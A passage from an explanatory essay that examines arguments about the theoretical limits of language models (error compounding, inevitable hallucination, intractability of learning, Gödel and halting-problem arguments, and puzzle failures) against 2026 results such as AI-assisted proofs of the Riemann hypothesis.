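Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that only a small share of tokens, about 9% in one study they cite, depends on distant context and matters much for correctness. This alone does not improve the chance of a perfect text. In a 10,000-token text with an average error rate of 0.1% per token, if all the errors fall on those 900 tokens, each has an error rate of 1.1%, and the chance of a perfect text is still about 0.004%. Arbuzov and colleagues get a higher chance by assuming that the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. If that number stopped at 50, the chance would be 57%. But the 9% figure is a fixed share of the text, so it does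 not support that assumption. They describe their account as a synthesis, not a derivation.

A better reply is that a model may be able to correct its mistakes. LeCun counts a token as an error only if no continuation could still lead to a correct answer. This definition rules out recovery, but it also excludes mistakes the model can still correct, so ε may be far below the rate of ordinary mistakes. If ε is instead the rate of ordinary mistakes, recovery is possible. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that recovery is impossible, measuring the distance from the correct text in a way that later tokens can never reduce.

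Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. If an answer goes off track with probability 0.001 per token and returns with probability 0.05, the share of time it spends on track approaches 0.05/0.051 ≈ 98% as it gets longer. Miranda suggests testing whether this model fits real systems better than (1 − ε)^n, but reports no results.

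Voting can also correct errors. If three independent attempts at a step each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, and the chance of getting 10,000 steps in a row right is 97%. With five attempts, the chance of getting a million steps right is 99%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that gave each step of a puzzle to separate runs of a language model, chose the answer by vote, and completed more than a million steps without a mistake. *LEAD* (2026) points out that if the model is consistently wrong on even one step, voting confirms the error, and later steps that run in isolation cannot repair it.

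An outside checker does not have this weakness. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If each line had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that nobody could repair, the chance that the whole proof was correct would be about 10^−7,560. With a checker that rejects faulty lines, a model that gets each line right half the time needs about 35 million attempts. The number of attempts grows in proportion to the proof's length, and the chance of success does not fall exponentially.

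A defender of LeCun could say that adding a checker is a major redesign. If so, LeCun's argument applies only to a model that works alone and never revises its output, which is much narrower than the claim that language models are doomed.

### "Hallucination is inevitable"

Two unrelated proofs stand behind this slogan. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli gave one in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), using the theory of computability:

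1. A language model is a computable function from prompts to answers. (True if it always gives the same answer to the same prompt.)
2. For every such function, there is a computable list of correct answers from which it differs on infinitely many prompts. (Proved.)
3. That list contains answers to questions people want to ask. (Unproved.)
4. Therefore every language model gives false answers in practice.

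The proof constructs the list of correct answers from the model. For yes-or-no questions, it can make each correct answer the opposite of the model's. This rules out a model that is right about every possible list, but not one that is right about the capitals of all countries. The same construction works against any computable method, including a calculator's.

Adam Kalai and colleagues use statistics instead in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Their argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays:

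1. Training on text makes a model calibrated, which means that the probabilities it assigns match actual frequencies. (Roughly true before later training.)
2. Many patternless facts appear exactly once in the training data. (Observed.)
3. A calibrated model that answers questions about such facts gets at least about that share of them wrong. (Proved, up to small corrections.)
4. A model has to answer every question. (False.)
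5. Therefore language models must hallucinate.

Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of the mentions concern people who appear only once. By a statistical rule of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, about 20% of further mentions will concern people who do not appear in the collection. A model can only guess their birthdays, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong.

Abstaining makes no difference to the computability argument, because Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli count every answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It makes a large difference to the statistical argument. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a program could answer from a database and otherwise reply "I don't know". Their theorem does not apply to such a program, because the program is not calibrated in the theorem's sense.

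"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes much of the problem of hallucination to the usual way of grading models. If wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can only help. The paper proposes giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, where t is a confidence level stated in the question. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so an answer that is right with probability p scores p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average. Answering then scores better on average than "I don't know" only if p is above 0.75.

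In an example OpenAI published in September 2025, its model o4-mini abstained on 1% of a set of short factual questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Abstaining reduced errors by about two thirds, while correct answers fell by only two percentage points. Errors remained because abstaining depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. Even a perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 95% confident will get up to 5% of its answers wrong.

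### "Learning human-like AI is intractable"

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer with every advantage. The engineer can use any learning method, has error-free data about human behaviour, and only has to predict that behaviour slightly better than chance. They argue that the task is still infeasible:

1. Creating human-like AI by learning means taking samples of situations and human responses, and finding a program below a given size that predicts the responses noticeably better than chance. (A definition.)
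2. No efficient method can do this for every distribution of situations and responses. (Proved, if no efficient algorithm, even one that uses random numbers, solves all problems in NP.)
3. Human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest of these distributions. (Unproved.)
4. Therefore nobody can create human-like AI by learning in a feasible amount of time.

The unproved assumption about NP is among the safest in complexity theory, and the refutations of autumn 2026 did not affect it. The problem is the step from all distributions to human behaviour. Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof allows arbitrary distributions, including those with no structure a learner could exploit. A problem that is hard in general can be easy on the cases that matter. For example, deciding whether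 a logical formula has a solution is NP-hard if clauses may have three entries, but easy if every clause has at most two.

Nothing in the proof is specific to intelligence, so it also applies to much simpler behaviour. When people label photographs as cats or dogs, the photographs are situations and the labels are responses. The same reasoning would show that no network can learn to tell cats from dogs better than chance, but networks have done this for many years.

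A defender can correctly answer that nobody has proved human behaviour is easy to learn, because nobody has stated exactly what structure it has. But that leaves open whether learning it is intractable. Guerzhoy identifies two obstacles to repairing the proof: defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the built-in preferences of particular learning methods.

Some human behaviour is infeasible to predict, such as the output of someone who encrypts messages with a secure cipher. But other people cannot predict it either, so failing to predict it does not make a system less human-like.

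### Gödel's theorem and the halting problem

1. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. (Proved by Alan Turing in 1936.)
2. Every AI system that runs on a computer is a program. (True.)
3. People can decide this, or can recognise truths that no program could prove. (Unproved.)
4. Therefore AI cannot match the human mind.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose developed versions of this argument based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, with rules that a computer can check, cannot prove some true statements. Mind Matters' *Programmer* (2024) contrasts humans with computers: "No computer knows when another computer will halt, though humans do."

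The Riemann hypothesis provides a counterexample. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that it is equivalent to the statement that, for every whole number n, the sum of n's divisors is at most H + e^H · ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. A program could check n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first failure. No person could say whether it would ever stop until Alpöge and Claude showed that it runs forever.

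The main objection to Lucas and Penrose is that people do not know that their own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's theorem lets someone recognise that an unprovable statement is true only if they know that the formal system is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, make this condition explicit and prove the narrower result that no system is at once accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning. An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may abstain, and a trusted system is one that people assume is accurate. A system that reasons at human level must be able to solve every case that a person can provably solve.

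Suppose a system A judges whether programs always stop. The proof constructs a program G that takes as input a program P and a record T of A's working. If T is a genuine record that ends with A approving P, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns something other than P's output. Otherwise G stops at once. If A is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that always stop. But then A cannot approve G. If it did, with record T, G running on (G, T) would have to return something different from its own output. Someone who trusts A can follow this proof and conclude that G always stops, a verdict A can never reach.

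The theorem is valid, but it does not give people a general advantage over machines. A second program that assumes A is accurate can also conclude that G stops, and the same construction then produces another program that this second program cannot approve. If A is inaccurate, the person's conclusion has no basis. The definition of human-level reasoning is also strict, since failing on one artificial program disqualifies a system that outperforms people at everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan note that looser definitions may allow all three properties at once.

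Press reports often leave out the comparison with people. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 2026) cites the halting problem against the idea that self-improving machines could eventually solve everything. It also cites Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, as proof that no AI can fully verify another. Turing's theorem does rule out a machine that answers every mathematical question, but Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. A verifier can still prove that a particular program, or every program in a restricted class, is safe.

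Learning has limits of this kind too. Antipov (2026), in *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?* ("Does AI really have no limits?"), reports on systems that researchers designed so that no algorithm can reliably learn their behaviour, even from unlimited data. In extreme cases, no method can do better than a coin flip. These limits apply to every algorithm, so they are not evidence that neural networks are worse than other methods.

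### Failures read as architectural limits

1. The models of a given year fail at a task beyond a certain size. (Observed.)
2. The architecture causes the failure, and not the training, the prompt, the limit on output or the test itself. (Needs separate evidence.)
3. Later models have the same kind of architecture. (Plausible, but companies no longer publish the details.)
4. Therefore better training will not help.

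*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, all of which require combining many small steps. GPT-4 multiplied 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers correctly, but only 4% of pairs of four-digit numbers. After training on a large set of multiplications, GPT-3 did well on sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. The paper concluded that transformers match pieces of calculations seen in training instead of learning the general procedure.

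In *"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM* (2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, wrote that a language model "never" induces a multiplication algorithm. He discussed a model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got about 85% of five-digit multiplications right and did worse on longer ones.

Multiplication is in TC0, so theory gave no reason to blame the architecture. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi (who had also worked on *Faith and Fate*) and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, to write out the steps of a multiplication, then gradually removed those steps from the training data. The model learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. With ordinary training, the same model did not get beyond four digits.

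Results on logic puzzles were similar. Bill Yuchen Lin, who also worked on *Faith and Fate*, later tested models on 1,000 such puzzles with other colleagues. GPT-4o solved about 32%, and o1, which writes a long chain of thought before answering, solved about 81%.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested o1-type models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. Accuracy was high for small stacks and fell to zero at around ten disks. Close to that point, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, and giving them the algorithm did not help.

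Alex Lawsen replied that flaws in the tests caused some of the failures. At ten tokens per move, the 13-disk puzzle takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, had no solution, but the test still marked models wrong for not solving them. Models succeeded when he asked for a program that prints the moves rather than a list of the moves.

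These objections do not explain all the failures. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks needs only about 10,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed at the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, although it could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31. A fixed limit on the number of reasoning steps cannot explain why the model failed at the shorter task. Familiarity is a more likely explanation, because the Tower of Hanoi is common in programming textbooks.

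Uncorrected errors would also produce a sudden collapse. If a model gets 0.3% of moves wrong and never corrects them, it solves 91% of puzzles with five disks, 5% with ten and almost none with twelve. The system that completed more than a million steps without an error was solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. It used ordinary language models, so dividing up the work and voting were enough to remove the limit.

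### What the proofs of 2026 refute

The survey by Yuan and colleagues treats low scores on hard mathematics as signs of an intrinsic difficulty with discrete reasoning. At the time, the best score on one research-level test was 29.2%. Before the end of 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved hundreds of other open problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that on a single evening in October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major problems.

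A single success refutes a claim that something can never happen. So these results refute the claims that systems built on language models cannot produce long, exact chains of reasoning, cannot find new mathematics, or can only repeat what is in their training data. They are also strong evidence against LeCun's 2024 list of things language models are not good for, which included reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use.

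In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof truly amazing but objects that AI did not find it alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and it relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean. Human guidance played a smaller part in the October results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Marcus's stronger point is that few fields have a checker like Lean, so success in mathematics does not guarantee the same reliability in medicine or business.

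The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics and does not affect the evidence about limits. A network that could not chain exact steps would not have produced a correct derivation, whether or not anyone understands it.

None of these successes contradicts a theorem. The TC0 bound applies to a single pass, and the systems that found the proofs wrote long chains of thought and used tools. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, and settling one famous case does not provide such a method. Finding a proof of a given length is NP-hard in general, but that does not make every proof hard to find. The bounds on learning an unknown parity apply to gradient descent, and a model that runs Gaussian elimination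 as a tool finds the parity by a different method.

The successes do not show that AI can solve everything either. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, and that none of the October results brought anyone closer to settling whether P equals NP.

### "Neural networks can learn anything"

People who expect no limits sometimes cite universal approximation:

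1. For every continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, some network comes as close to it as desired. (Proved.)
2. That network is small enough to build. (False for some functions.)
3. Training finds its weights from a feasible amount of data. (False for some functions.)
4. Therefore networks can learn anything.

Polynomials also satisfy the first premise, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 for functions of one variable. So does a table that stores the function's value at enough points. Nobody concludes from this that polynomials or tables can learn to translate text. Networks must be better at this because of properties other than universal approximation, such as which functions they can represent compactly and which weights training tends to find.

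The argument from Turing-completeness has a similar gap, because someone still has to find the right weights or prompt for each algorithm. A commenter on Fortnow's 2025 post wrote that access to a Python interpreter is enough to make a system Turing-complete. That is true if memory is unlimited, but Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few fixed rules, is also Turing-complete and does not learn.

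An optimist could appeal instead to Abbe and Sandon's theorem that stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that is efficiently learnable. This is the best theoretical support for the claim because it covers training as well as expressivity. However, the theorem requires a purpose-built network and does not cover tasks that no efficient method can learn.

The record of 2026 is better evidence for optimism than any of these theorems, because training has found weights for many tasks that critics had declared out of reach. That evidence concerns particular systems and tasks, so it supports a forecast that progress will continue but does not prove that progress has no limit.
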